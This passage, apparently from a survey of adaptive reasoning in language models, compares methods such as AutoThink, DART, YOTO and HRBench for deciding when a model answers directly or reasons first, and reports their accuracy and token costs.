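Learned switches seem to distinguish easier questions from harder ones. On MATH, AutoThink was right on 90.1% of the problems it answered without thinking and 56.4% of those it thought about. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) reports a similar method that skipped thinking on up to 77.6% of MATH-500 problems and thought more often on harder competition problems. Its direct answers were also more accurate than its answers after thinking. We would expect this difference in accuracy if the switch leaves the hard problems for thinking, so it doesn't mean that thinking lowered accuracy.

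### Answering first and reasoning only in doubt

A developer can also build a switch without retraining the model, by getting a direct answer to every question and asking for reasoning only when that answer seems doubtful. If c<sub>D</sub> is the cost of the direct answer, c<sub>R</sub> the cost of reasoning and s the share of doubtful answers, then

cost per question = c<sub>D</sub> + s × c<sub>R</sub>

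With the StrategyQA timings and reasoning on 30% of the questions, this comes to about 3.7 seconds instead of 11.88. The direct answers add only 0.09 seconds, so the total depends almost entirely on how often the model has to reason.

*Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (2025) compares four ways to detect doubt:

- the probabilities of the answer's tokens;
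- the gap between the model's top choices;
- the probability the model gives to the statement that its answer is true;
- the confidence it states in words.

A developer should be wary of the last, since Theron found that small models stated very high confidence even in their wrong steps.

Disagreement between a model's answers is another sign of doubt. *DART* (2026) has the model draft several direct answers, accepts them if they all agree, and otherwise switches to thinking. Tan and colleagues tested this on their vision-language models. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 75.1% with 7,700 tokens per problem, compared with 75.2% and 9,100 tokens when it thought every time. The 2-billion-parameter model scored 65.2%, five points higher than when it thought every time, with the same number of tokens.

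YOTO samples up to four direct answers and weights each by an estimate of how likely it is to be right. If no answer gets enough support, the model reasons through the question once. A small classifier monitors the model's internal state during this attempt and stops it if it seems likely to fail. YOTO then samples additional direct answers to decide the question.

YOTO averaged 50.3%, 66.7% and 77.0% accuracy at the three model sizes, the highest of the methods compared at each size. At the two smaller sizes, a plain vote over eight direct answers came within about one point, so the switch mattered mainly for the largest model, where it added 3.4 points. At all three sizes, YOTO also used more tokens than always thinking.

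A simple prompt can be enough for a larger model to choose when to think before answering. *HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared methods of switching between thinking and answering directly on mathematics, science and programming problems. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 40.9% when it always thought and 42.4% when it always answered directly. With a prompt that let it choose, it scored 47.6% and used 24% fewer tokens than when it always thought.

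These averages combine tasks with very different results. Thinking raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score on a 30-problem maths competition from 53.3% to 70.0%, but lowered its score on one set of programming problems from 35.9% to 21.6%. A developer with only one kind of task might therefore do well without a switch.

The 2-billion-parameter model didn't benefit from switching. It scored 18.7% when it always answered directly and 11.8% when it always thought. The three switches that required no training scored between 13.2% and 14.1%, and each used far more tokens than answering directly.
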